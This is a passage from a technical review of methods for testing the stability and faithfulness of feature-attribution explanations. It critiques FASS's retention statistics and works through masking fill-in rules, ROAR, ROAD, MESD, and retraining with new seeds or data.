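Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar concede that the gap between geometric and photometric changes is mainly between rotation and noise, because very few pairs were retained under the other three changes. The published retention rates also seem to contradict each other. The highest rates on any dataset for the five changes are 88.1, 0.6, 9.0, 94.4 and 11.7%. These average 40.8%, so no dataset's average over all five changes can be higher, yet the paper reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet.

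The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* lists the rate for every network and dataset, and these rates explain most of the conflict. ImageNet's 63.3% is an average over only rotation and noise. Over all five changes, it would be about 25%. The averages for the other two datasets include all five, so the paper's claim that ImageNet keeps the most predictions comes from an unequal comparison. COCO is slightly ahead on either basis, with 67% for rotation and noise and 27% for all five.

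The averages for each change contain a different error. Counting all four ImageNet rates as zero gives exactly the published rotation average of 30.9%. The published ranges for rotation and noise also start at 0.0%, although the supplement has no rate below 11.6% for either.

| Change | Published mean retention | Mean of the supplement's 12 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 30.9% | 49.3% |
| Shift | 0.1% | about 0.1% |
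| Brightness | 0.8% | about 0.8% |
| Noise | 34.5% | 55.8% |
| JPEG | 1.0% | about 1.0% |

A smaller discrepancy is that the highest noise rate in the supplement is 90.6%, not 94.4%. The published averages for noise and for COCO would both be correct if the four COCO noise rates added up to about 30 points more than the supplement lists, so those averages may come from an earlier run.

The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent with the retention rates. According to the paper, every condition retained at least 553 pairs. But 32 of the 60 combinations of network, dataset and change have a retention rate below 0.1%, which means fewer than 40 pairs on ImageNet and fewer than 10 on CIFAR-10.

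The near-zero rates are hard to believe. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black border left by a shift disrupts the networks' predictions, but a 15-degree rotation blackens slightly more of the image than a 20-pixel shift (about 10.1% against 8.9%), and ResNet-50 kept its prediction for 58.8% of the rotated ImageNet images. The rates are also hard to reconcile with *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and 72.6% after a translation done by cropping. At least 52.9% of the images must therefore have been classified correctly both times, and so kept their class. The two papers' settings differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between 53% and less than 0.1%.

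The COCO networks have 80 outputs, so picking a class at random would preserve the prediction 1.25% of the time. A rate below 0.1% looks more like a fault in the processing or record-keeping than a sensitive network. Rerunning the published code could show which it is. Until then, the scores for shifts and brightness, and nearly all the scores for compression, are best ignored.

### What survives in the scores

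The composite scores are also inconsistent. Grad-CAM's published ImageNet average is 0.722, yet the text gives 0.790 for the network on which it did worst. Averaging the supplement's scores with equal weights gives 0.519 for geometric changes, 0.607 for photometric changes and 0.591 for compression, instead of the published 0.497, 0.557 and 0.576. Geometric changes still score lowest, but the published figures can't be exact.

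Rotation and noise are the only changes with enough pairs throughout. Averaged over the four networks, the supplement's scores for them are:

| Explainer | CIFAR-10: rotation / noise | ImageNet: rotation / noise | COCO: rotation / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.57 |
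| LIME | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.42 |

Grad-CAM leads in every column. Over all 60 combinations it loses only twice, both times to Integrated Gradients on shifted CIFAR-10 images, where few pairs remain. The results contradict the claim that rotation is always more disruptive than noise. On CIFAR-10, noise disturbed Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP slightly more than rotation did, and on COCO the same was true of LIME. The strengths of the rotation and noise are also arbitrary, and a 5-degree rotation might well have been less disruptive than the noise on ImageNet too.

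Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also conclude that the choice of explainer matters more than the choice of network. They report an average gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and a largest difference of 0.09 between networks for any one explainer. But in the supplement, Grad-CAM's average on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.555 on ResNet-50 to 0.719 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a difference of 0.16. The choice of explainer probably still matters more, but by a smaller margin than they report.

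The COCO results have a further problem. ImageNet networks have 1,000 outputs, so FASS replaces the last layer with a new one that has 80, one for each COCO category. The paper also says the networks were not fine-tuned on the target datasets. If that includes the new layer, its weights are random, and the output labeled "bicycle" has nothing to do with bicycles. The explanations then describe arbitrary mixtures of the network's features.

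For CIFAR-10, FASS keeps the original 1,000 outputs, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that mismatched classes don't matter because both images in a pair pass through the same layer. This argument supports using the comparison to test the explainer on some fixed function, but not to learn how networks recognise COCO objects. An untrained layer may also inflate retention. If one output happens to have large weights on features that are active in most images, it will be the top prediction for nearly every image, whether or not the image has been changed. This could explain why ResNet-50 kept 88.1% of its predictions on rotated COCO images but only 58.8% on ImageNet, where its last layer was trained.

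### Rotated images and unrotated maps

FASS compares the maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by about 13 pixels. Suppose the highest scores all lie in a disc 10 pixels across at that distance. If the explainer marks exactly the same part of the object after the rotation, the two discs don't overlap and the Jaccard index is zero, so a perfect result counts as a failure.

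What one should want from such a map is equivariance, meaning that the map of the rotated image equals the rotated map of the original. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measure it by

$$\text{Equiv}(E, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big(E(gx),\; gE(x)\big),$$

where $G$ is a set of transformations that leave the model's output unchanged and $s$ is the cosine similarity. FASS in effect compares $E(gx)$ with $E(x)$. That is the right comparison for noise, brightness and compression, which leave everything in place, but not for rotation and shifting.

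The mismatch favours Grad-CAM. On the convolutional networks, its map starts as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide after enlargement, so a movement of 13 pixels is less than half a cell. Misalignment can't be the whole reason for Grad-CAM's lead, because Grad-CAM also leads under noise, but a coarse grid smooths out the effects of noise too. Reducing every explainer's map to 7 by 7 before the comparison would show how much of the lead comes from resolution.

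Comparing unaligned maps can even raise the score of a defective map. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, targets grid-like patterns that come from the network's architecture and stay in place whatever the image shows. It averages over slightly transformed copies of the input to suppress the parts of a map that don't move with the image. In FASS, those fixed patterns would make the two maps look more alike.

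Aligning the maps wouldn't remove all the instability, though. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient- and perturbation-based maps are equivariant under three conditions: the model must be exactly invariant, the transformation must leave the explainer's baseline image unchanged, and the transformation must only rearrange pixels. The black baseline in FASS meets the second condition. A 15-degree rotation breaks the third, because it blends neighbouring pixels and cuts off the corners. Ordinary networks also break the first, and small violations can matter a great deal. In one of their experiments, a network's predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the equivariance of its gradients collapsed.

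Horizontal flips avoid the blending problem because they only rearrange pixels. Jiao and colleagues measured how much the important regions overlapped before and after a flip, with a penalty for very large regions, and ViT-B/16 scored only 0.14. Fine-tuning the network to select corresponding regions raised the score to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from the model and not from misalignment. For rotation, a tester could rotate the second map back and compare only the area visible in both images. The tester could also rotate an unchanged map there and back to measure how much the blending alone reduces similarity.

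### Which inputs the filter keeps

Filtering by class also changes which images the score describes. For an input at distance $m$ from a linear boundary between two classes, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the class unchanged with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% on the boundary, 84% at a distance of $\sigma$ and 98% at $2\sigma$. The score therefore gives most weight to inputs far from the boundary, but someone who consults an explanation may care most about the uncertain cases near it.

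The effect can distort comparisons between models. Suppose 60% of the images are easy, with an explanation similarity of 0.8, and 40% are hard, with a similarity of 0.4. A network whose prediction never changes scores 0.64. A network with equally stable explanations whose prediction changes on every hard image scores 0.8, because the filter removes those images. In FASS, Integrated Gradients scored 0.497 on ViT-B/16 and 0.483 on ConvNeXt-Tiny under rotation on ImageNet, but ViT-B/16 kept 35.7% of its predictions and ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 68.3%, so the two scores describe different sets of images. Scoring both networks only on images where both keep their predictions would make the comparison fair, but it would leave even fewer hard cases.

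### Judging similarity by the output

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to the usual choice of perturbed inputs for a related reason. Two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model, and a test that assumes they are will mix the explainer's weaknesses with the model's. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half of the noisy copies, and a limit of 0.06 changed it in 85%.

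They propose to define similarity partly by the model's output. Let $F_y$ be the logit (the raw output score) of the class $y$ predicted for $x$. An input $\tilde x$ counts as similar if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

and the robustness score is the explanation drift over such inputs. To produce these inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate generative network for each image on about 1,500 copies of it. Extra terms in the training loss control the logit and encourage the same predicted class.

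They compared well-trained and deliberately undertrained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On each dataset, their score ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks, while an older sensitivity score changed the order. They take this as evidence that their score isolates the explainer from the network. That doesn't quite follow, because the score uses raw distances and so, like max-sensitivity, favours explainers with small attribution values. The best explainer for a well-trained network also may not be the best for an undertrained one.

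The printed loss is also nearly the reverse of the definition. It penalises a generated image when its logit has dropped by less than $\delta$, but not when the drop is larger. The other loss terms limit how far the image can stray, and the reported logit differences stay within $\delta$, so this could be a misprint.

The two approaches can give completely different results for a borderline input. Suppose a two-class model gives an image logits of 2.1 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", and three changes to the image are all within the size limit $\rho$.

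| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat | Same class? | Cat logit within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 2.0 | 52% | | |
| Darker copy | 1.95 | 2.05 | 48% | no | yes |
| Sharper copy | 7.0 | 1.0 | 99.8% | yes | no |
| Tilted copy | 2.1 | 9.0 | 0.1% | no | yes |

The class filter discards the darker copy, whose output has hardly changed, and keeps the sharper one, whose prediction has gone from uncertain to nearly certain. With $\delta = 0.5$, the logit rule more sensibly keeps the darker copy and discards the sharper one. But it also accepts the tilted copy, because it ignores the dog logit. In practice, Kiourti and colleagues train their generator to preserve the class, which should exclude both the tilted and the darker copy. They also set $\delta = 5$, which admits the sharper one. With these settings, their method makes the same three choices as the class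 filter.

If the tester limited the change in every class's probability to, say, 10 percentage points, the darker copy would pass and the other two would fail. The top class switches in the darker copy, so the tester would have to explain "cat" in both images. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar consider a limit on the change in confidence, but only in addition to the class filter, which would still discard the darker copy.

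## Masking features

Masking is meant to remove a feature, as when a sensor fails or a patient misses a blood test, whereas adding noise or rotating a photograph changes the values of features. Most models need a value for every feature, so the tester has to supply a replacement for each one masked. What a masking test measures therefore depends on which features the tester masks, how many, and what replaces them.

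### Which features, and how many

Masking features at random imitates missing data, and a tester can measure how much the explanation changes, just as with noise. Other masking tests usually compare only predictions. They mask either the features the explanation ranks highest, to see whether the prediction depends on them, or all the other features, to see whether the top-ranked ones are enough to preserve the prediction.

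Masking a feature and masking everything except that feature can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two smoke detectors goes off, and both have gone off. Masking just one detector leaves the alarm on, so neither seems to matter. But masking everything except one detector also leaves the alarm on, so that detector is enough to keep it on.

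The number of masked features matters most on tables with few features. If a test masks each feature with probability 0.1, an input with ten features is unchanged in 35% of draws, and those draws count as perfectly stable. In a colour image with 150,528 values, about a tenth of the values are masked in every draw. Masking a fixed number of features in each draw avoids the problem.

Even a perfect explanation should change when a feature is masked. For the linear model $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ from earlier, interventional SHAP gives scores of 1 and 0.5 at (1, 1). Masking feature 1 by setting it to its mean, zero, changes the scores to 0 and 0.5. The drift is 1, and all of it comes from the masked feature, whose score should fall to zero. A tester who compares only the features that stay visible would find no drift.

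### Three ways to fill the gap

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe the common fill-in rules with one formula. Let $S$ be the set of visible features and $\bar S$ the masked ones. The prediction from the visible features alone is

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution that supplies the missing values. The rules differ only in $q$. In the table, $b$ is a baseline that the tester chooses, such as zero or the mean, and $X$ is a random record from the data.

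| Fill-in rule | Prediction from the visible features | Fault detector's output |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ | 1 |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | 2 |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | 0.02 |

The last column is for a fault detector, $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, that compares the two thermometers from earlier (correlation 0.99). At (1, 1) the readings agree, so the output is 0. The column gives the output after the tester masks the second thermometer, with zero as the fixed value.

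Filling in a fixed value gives the model's output if the second thermometer read exactly zero. Marginal fill-in gives the average output if the second thermometer's reading were replaced with one from a random day. Conditional fill-in gives the output to expect when only the first reading is available. That output stays near zero because the two readings nearly always agree.

Marginal fill-in takes all the missing values from the same record, so they fit each other but may not fit the visible values. An explainer needs a complete input rather than an average prediction, so a tester who recomputes the explanation has to draw one set of missing values at a time. Under marginal or conditional fill-in, the randomness of those draws adds to the drift.

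### The off-distribution problem

Masking is usually criticised for creating inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier, a ResNet-50, labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% once they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The masked images still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

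Conditional fill-in avoids this in principle, because the missing values then fit the visible ones. In practice nobody knows the conditional distribution, so a second model has to estimate it, and Lin and colleagues describe the available procedures as complex and error-prone. For the fault detector, the conditional output at (1, 1) is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. If the second model estimates $\rho$ as 0.9 instead of 0.99, the output is 0.2 instead of 0.02. The tester would see ten times the true effect because of an error in the second model, not in the detector. Refitting the second model between two runs could also produce drift when the detector hasn't changed.

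Conditional fill-in can also hide what a model uses. The fault detector relies equally on both thermometers, yet masking one barely changes its output. Realistic fill-in values also leave out inputs such as (1, 0), the kind of mismatch the detector is meant to catch. Such fill-in values are more useful for explaining a routine prediction.

### How the fill-in rule limits drift

SHAP, LIME and occlusion compute their scores by masking features, so each needs a rule for filling in the masked values. A masking test also needs a fill-in rule, which may differ from the explainer's. Lin and colleagues prove limits on how much such explanations can change when the input or the model changes, and these limits depend on the explainer's fill-in rule.

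Lin and colleagues assume that the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, and that it stays between $-B$ and $B$. Under fixed or marginal fill-in, the same values fill the gaps before and after the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, so each prediction from a set of visible features changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. Under conditional fill-in, moving a visible feature also changes the distribution of the hidden ones. They assume that this distribution changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, measured by total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). This can add up to $2BM\|x-x'\|$ to the change in the prediction.

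A Shapley score is a weighted average of differences between two such predictions, so it moves at most twice as far as either of them. Combining all $d$ scores gives

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt d\; g\,\|x-x'\|_2, \qquad g = \begin{cases} L & \text{fixed or marginal}\\ L+2BM & \text{conditional.}\end{cases}$$

For normally distributed features with covariance $\Sigma$, they show that $M = \frac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$ is large enough, where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. This $M$ is zero for independent standardised features and about 5 for the two thermometers. For a classifier with $L = 1$ and $B = 1$, conditional fill-in therefore raises $g$ from 1 to about 11. A direct calculation for this case shows that $M = 2.8$ is enough, which lowers $g$ to 6.6.

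Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, and the one for interventional SHAP is conservative for the linear model. A shift of length 0.1 can move the scores by at most 0.1, but the bound is 0.32. The bound for conditional fill-in doesn't apply, because a linear model's output has no limit $B$. Direct computation shows that the same shift can move conditional SHAP scores by up to 0.15, more than the interventional ones.

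The extra movement comes from shifts that push the two readings apart. When both readings rise together, as they nearly always do, the conditional scores move slightly less than the interventional ones (0.075 versus 0.079). Independent noise will therefore make conditional SHAP look less stable than noise that follows the correlations in the data would.

The order reverses when the model changes. If $f'$ replaces $f$, the scores move by at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. For fixed and marginal fill-in, that maximum runs over every conceivable input, but for conditional fill-in it runs only over inputs that the data can contain. A finer version holds for any region $R$ of the input space:

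$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)| \;\le\; Q\,\max_{R}|f-f'| + 2B(1-Q),$$

where $Q$ is the probability that a filled-in input lands in $R$. Suppose two classifiers with $B = 1$ differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs. If every filled-in input is realistic, their predictions from the visible features also differ by at most 0.01. If one filled-in input in ten is unrealistic, the limit jumps to 0.21.

Lin and colleagues connect this result to work by Slack and colleagues, who modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Two models can agree on all real data and still get different explanations if the explainer queries them on other inputs. In experiments with logistic regression on synthetic data, Lin and colleagues confirmed that conditional fill-in made explanations more robust to this kind of model change. But their proofs assume that the conditional distribution is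 known exactly, so the limits don't account for errors in estimating it.

### Noise and masking in one score

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, apply noise and masking together. Their aim is to measure fairness, by checking whether some groups, such as Black women, get less stable explanations than others. For each person they generate perturbed copies

$$x^{(k)} = x + \eta^{(k)} - m^{(k)}\odot x + m^{(k)}\odot b .$$

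Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, $m$ is a random list of zeros and ones that marks the features to mask, $b$ holds the baseline values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A visible feature has $m_j = 0$ and becomes $x_j + \eta_j$. A masked feature has $m_j = 1$ and becomes

$$x_j + \eta_j - x_j + b_j = b_j + \eta_j .$$

In the combined formula, a masked feature's original value cancels but the noise remains, so the test never masks a feature without adding noise. This conflicts with Popoola and Sheppard's separate definition of masking, in which a masked feature takes exactly the baseline value.

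The leftover noise can matter a lot, because each explainer's scores are also scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1. Suppose a draw masks both features of the linear model, with a baseline of zero. The SHAP scores are then $\eta_1$ and $0.5\eta_2$, and the scaling enlarges these tiny numbers to the size of ordinary scores. The resulting signs and ranks come entirely from the noise. Draws that mask every feature are rare when there are many features, but the scaling also causes problems in ordinary draws. If only feature 1 is masked and the noise is negligible, the scaled scores go from (0.67, 0.33) to (0, 1). The visible feature's score triples, although SHAP described the model correctly both times.

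A single score from this test also can't distinguish drift caused by noise from drift caused by masking. The mean squared change in a feature is $\sigma^2 + p\,(x_j - b_j)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is the masking probability. On standardised data with the mean as baseline, this averages $\sigma^2 + p$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1$, the total is 0.11, and masking accounts for 91% of it. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $p = 0.02$, the total is again 0.11, but noise accounts for 82%. For a linear model, unscaled SHAP scores would have the same root-mean-square drift in both cases.

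A group with a low score might therefore have explanations that are sensitive to small measurement errors, to missing values, or only to the two together. Running the test with noise alone, with masking alone, and with both would show which is the case.

Popoola and Sheppard tested how their final measure, the weighted gap in stability between groups, responds to some of the settings. On income data it rose from 0.001 to 0.006 as $\sigma$ went from 0.01 to 0.5. It didn't depend on whether masked features were filled in with zero, the mean or the median. This is only weak evidence that the fill-in value doesn't matter, because zero is the mean of a standardised feature. They didn't vary the masking probability.

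The scale of the stability score is misleading as well. For each person the score is

$$S(x) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^{(k)})\|_2},$$

where $\phi$ is a weighted average of the scaled explanations from several explainers. Popoola and Sheppard write that highly inconsistent explanations approach zero. They can't, because of the scaling. Each explainer's absolute scores sum to 1, so those of the weighted average sum to at most 1. The Euclidean length of a vector never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries, so

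$$\|\phi-\phi'\|_2 \le \|\phi\|_2+\|\phi'\|_2 \le \|\phi\|_1+\|\phi'\|_1 \le 2,$$

and every term in the average is at least $1/(1+2) = 1/3$.

The score reaches one third only if a single feature carries all the weight and its sign flips in every draw. If all the weight moves from one feature to another, the distance is $\sqrt2$ and the score is 0.41. With 100 equally important features, reversing every sign moves the explanation by only 0.2, which gives a score of 0.83. On data about repeat offending, the groups' scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. A score of 0.83 can mean a fairly steady explanation or a complete reversal, depending on how the explainer spreads weight over the features. Rescaling to $(3S-1)/2$ would bring the minimum back to zero but wouldn't solve this problem.

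### Masking followed by retraining

Hooker and colleagues respond to the off-distribution problem by letting a model get used to the masking. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), measures faithfulness:

1. Train a network and compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training images, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images. Repeat this five times.
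4. Compare the accuracy with the result of masking random pixels. A larger drop counts in the explainer's favour.

In an artificial example of what retraining can correct, Hooker and colleagues generated data in which only four of 16 features carried information, and masked the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the useless features had been important, but with retraining it held steady until masking reached the informative ones.

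On three large collections of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals) and SmoothGrad all did worse than random masking. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages squared scores and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. The full set of experiments, which also included a version that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, required 540 masked datasets and five networks for each.

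One objection to retraining is that it tests a different network from the one whose predictions were explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they accept that another feature may have carried the same information.

That second possibility can make a correct explanation fail. Suppose a model uses only the first thermometer, and the explanation correctly attributes its predictions entirely to that thermometer. After masking, the retrained model switches to the second thermometer, which accounts for 98% of the variance in the first, so accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues suggest masking at several levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. But this still shows what any model could learn from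 the data. *GANMEX* (2020), which also uses ROAR, describes the test as more of an indicator of how well an explainer finds the dataset's key features.

A drop in accuracy isn't reliable evidence either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) masked 90% of each photograph in a bird dataset without using any explanation. The retrained network reached 62.0% accuracy when they masked scattered pixels, but only 5.3% when they masked a single random rectangle. An explainer that marks compact regions can therefore do well simply because of their shape.

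Song and colleagues also blurred the maps from real explainers. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur. Some of that gain may be genuine, since smoothing can remove noise from a map. The rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contained no information about the model.

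### Testing without retraining

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows another way the mask can affect the result. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, so masking leaves a hole there. The retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so the explainer scores badly even though it marked the correct pixels.

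They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $x'$ be the masked image, $M$ the mask, $C$ the class, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if a network can tell which pixels are masked, and this is easy when they are all filled with one colour. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images.

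To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they find the values by solving a system of linear equations. They add a little noise to make the result harder to recognise. This method approximates conditional fill-in with little computation, using linear interpolation as the second model.

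With this fill-in rule, retraining hardly affected how eight explainers ranked. The rank correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least relevant first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour instead, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. They therefore dropped the retraining and named the test ROAD (Remove And Debias). It takes less than 1% of ROAR's running time and tests the same network that the explainer explained.

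This answers the objection about the wrong model, but other objections remain. Agreement with a retrained network shows that skipping retraining changes the ranking little, but both rankings could still be wrong. The two removal orders also still produce different rankings, with a correlation of 0.58 without retraining (up from 0.01 with a fixed colour). In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring improved ROAD scores in 76 to 78 of 81 comparisons, so ROAD seems to favour compact masks, as ROAR does.

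### Keeping features instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes ROAR's poor results for well-known explainers partly to negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with strongly negative scores remain. These can be highly informative, because a negative score often indicates evidence for a different class.

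Cai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that removing features with positive scores can even make the remaining features more informative. Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 images each, and a wing shape appears in 60 birds, 40 kites and no other images. The shape has a positive score for "bird" and a negative score for "kite", so ROAR removes it from the birds and leaves it in the kites. This raises the chance that an image with the shape is a kite from 40% to 100%, and the retrained network can use the shape to recognise kites.

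A feature can have a negative score even if it raises the network's raw output for the class. In a two-class model, if a feature raises the raw output for "kite" from 0 to 1 and for "bird" from 0 to 2, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 27%. An explanation of that probability will correctly give the feature a negative score.

Cai and colleagues propose ranking features by the absolute value of their scores, so that features with large negative scores are removed too. They also propose keeping the top-ranked features and masking the rest, so that an explanation doesn't have to find every useful feature. To reduce computation and stay closer to the original model, they replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training from the original weights. Their fastest version updates only the last layer, using 10% of the training images, and runs about 100 times faster than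 full retraining.

They then compare two curves as the share of masked features grows from 10% to 90%. One curve shows the network's accuracy when it keeps the highest-scoring features, and the other shows its accuracy when the features with the largest absolute scores are masked. The area between the curves should be large for a good explainer and about zero for a random one.

| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
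|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 photographs | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

In the three smaller experiments, all three explainers did worse than random under the original ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues had found. Under the new tests, Integrated Gradients performs best on every network except the Swin transformer, where it does little better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because the gradient is nearly flat along most of the path from the baseline to the input, or because the effects of interacting features cancel out.

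The fault detector's function, $(x_1-x_2)^2$, illustrates the cancellation. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the two readings are always equal, so the gradient is zero throughout. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both thermometers a score of zero, although the output depends on both. Adding noise to the path prevents the cancellation, and with this change Integrated Gradients scored 30.05 on the Swin transformer and 30.07 on ResNet-50.

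The test gives Integrated Gradients a built-in advantage because it fills in masked features with the same baseline that the explainer uses. Cai and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the scores only have meaning relative to that baseline. They also treat the high ranking of Integrated Gradients as evidence that the test works, because theory predicts that ranking. This reasoning is somewhat circular, although the result on the Swin transformer shows that the test can contradict the theory.

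A fixed baseline also makes the mask visible again. When the test keeps the top features, a mask whose shape reveals the class raises accuracy and makes the explainer look better. When Rong and colleagues used a fixed colour, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked first among four related explainers when they removed the least relevant pixels first, and last when they removed the most relevant first. Updating only the last layer probably limits this effect, because the earlier layers can't learn to recognise the mask's outline.

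None of these retraining or fine-tuning tests produces a stability score, because none compares two explanations of the same input. The explainer runs once on each original image, and the test then measures a network's accuracy. Suppose an explainer gives all the credit to the first thermometer on one run and to the second on the next. Keeping either thermometer and retraining gives nearly the same accuracy, even though the explanation has changed completely. To measure stability with the same set-up, a tester would have to run the explainer again, on the masked images or on the retrained networks, and compare the explanations.

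## Retraining with new seeds or new data

ROAR uses retraining to test faithfulness, but retraining can also test stability if the tester compares the old and new models' explanations of the same input. The result depends on what the tester changes before retraining.

### What each kind of retraining measures

Training a neural network involves chance even when the data stay the same. The weights start at random values, and the training examples are used in a random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Numbers called seeds determine these random choices, so a tester can vary the choices by changing the seeds.

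A tester can also change the data. If $E$ is one feature's score, $D$ the dataset and $s$ the seed, the variance of the score over new datasets and new seeds splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(E) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(E \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[E \mid D]\big).$$

The term with $\mathrm{Var}_s$ comes from chance in training, and the term with $\mathrm{Var}_D$ from the choice of data. Changing only the seed does not measure the data term, which can be larger. The table shows this for the two-feature model from earlier, fitted by least squares to 100 points. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two coefficients, whose true value is 0.5.

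| What changes | What the spread measures | Spread in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order or dropout masks | chance in training on this dataset | 0 |
| Bootstrap sample | an estimate of sampling error | about 1.41 |
| Random 80% subsample | sampling error, understated | about 0.71 |
| Fresh sample | sampling error | 1.41 |
| Shifted data | a change in the population, plus sampling error | depends on the shift |

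Least squares has a single solution, so new seeds change nothing and the explanation would look perfectly stable in a seed test. But retraining on a fresh sample reverses the order of the features 36% of the time.

Networks rarely have a single solution, and training may stop before it reaches one. The small model shows how the initial weights can then still affect the explanation. Suppose the least-squares coefficients for a dataset are exactly 1 and 0.5, and an analyst estimates them by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a step size of 0.5. Each step removes 99.5% of the error in the sum of the coefficients but only 0.5% of the error in their difference. After 100 steps, the sum and most predictions are correct, but 61% of the initial error in the difference remains. If the initial weights are standard normal draws, feature 2 ranks first in about 41% of runs after 100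 steps and almost never after 1,000.

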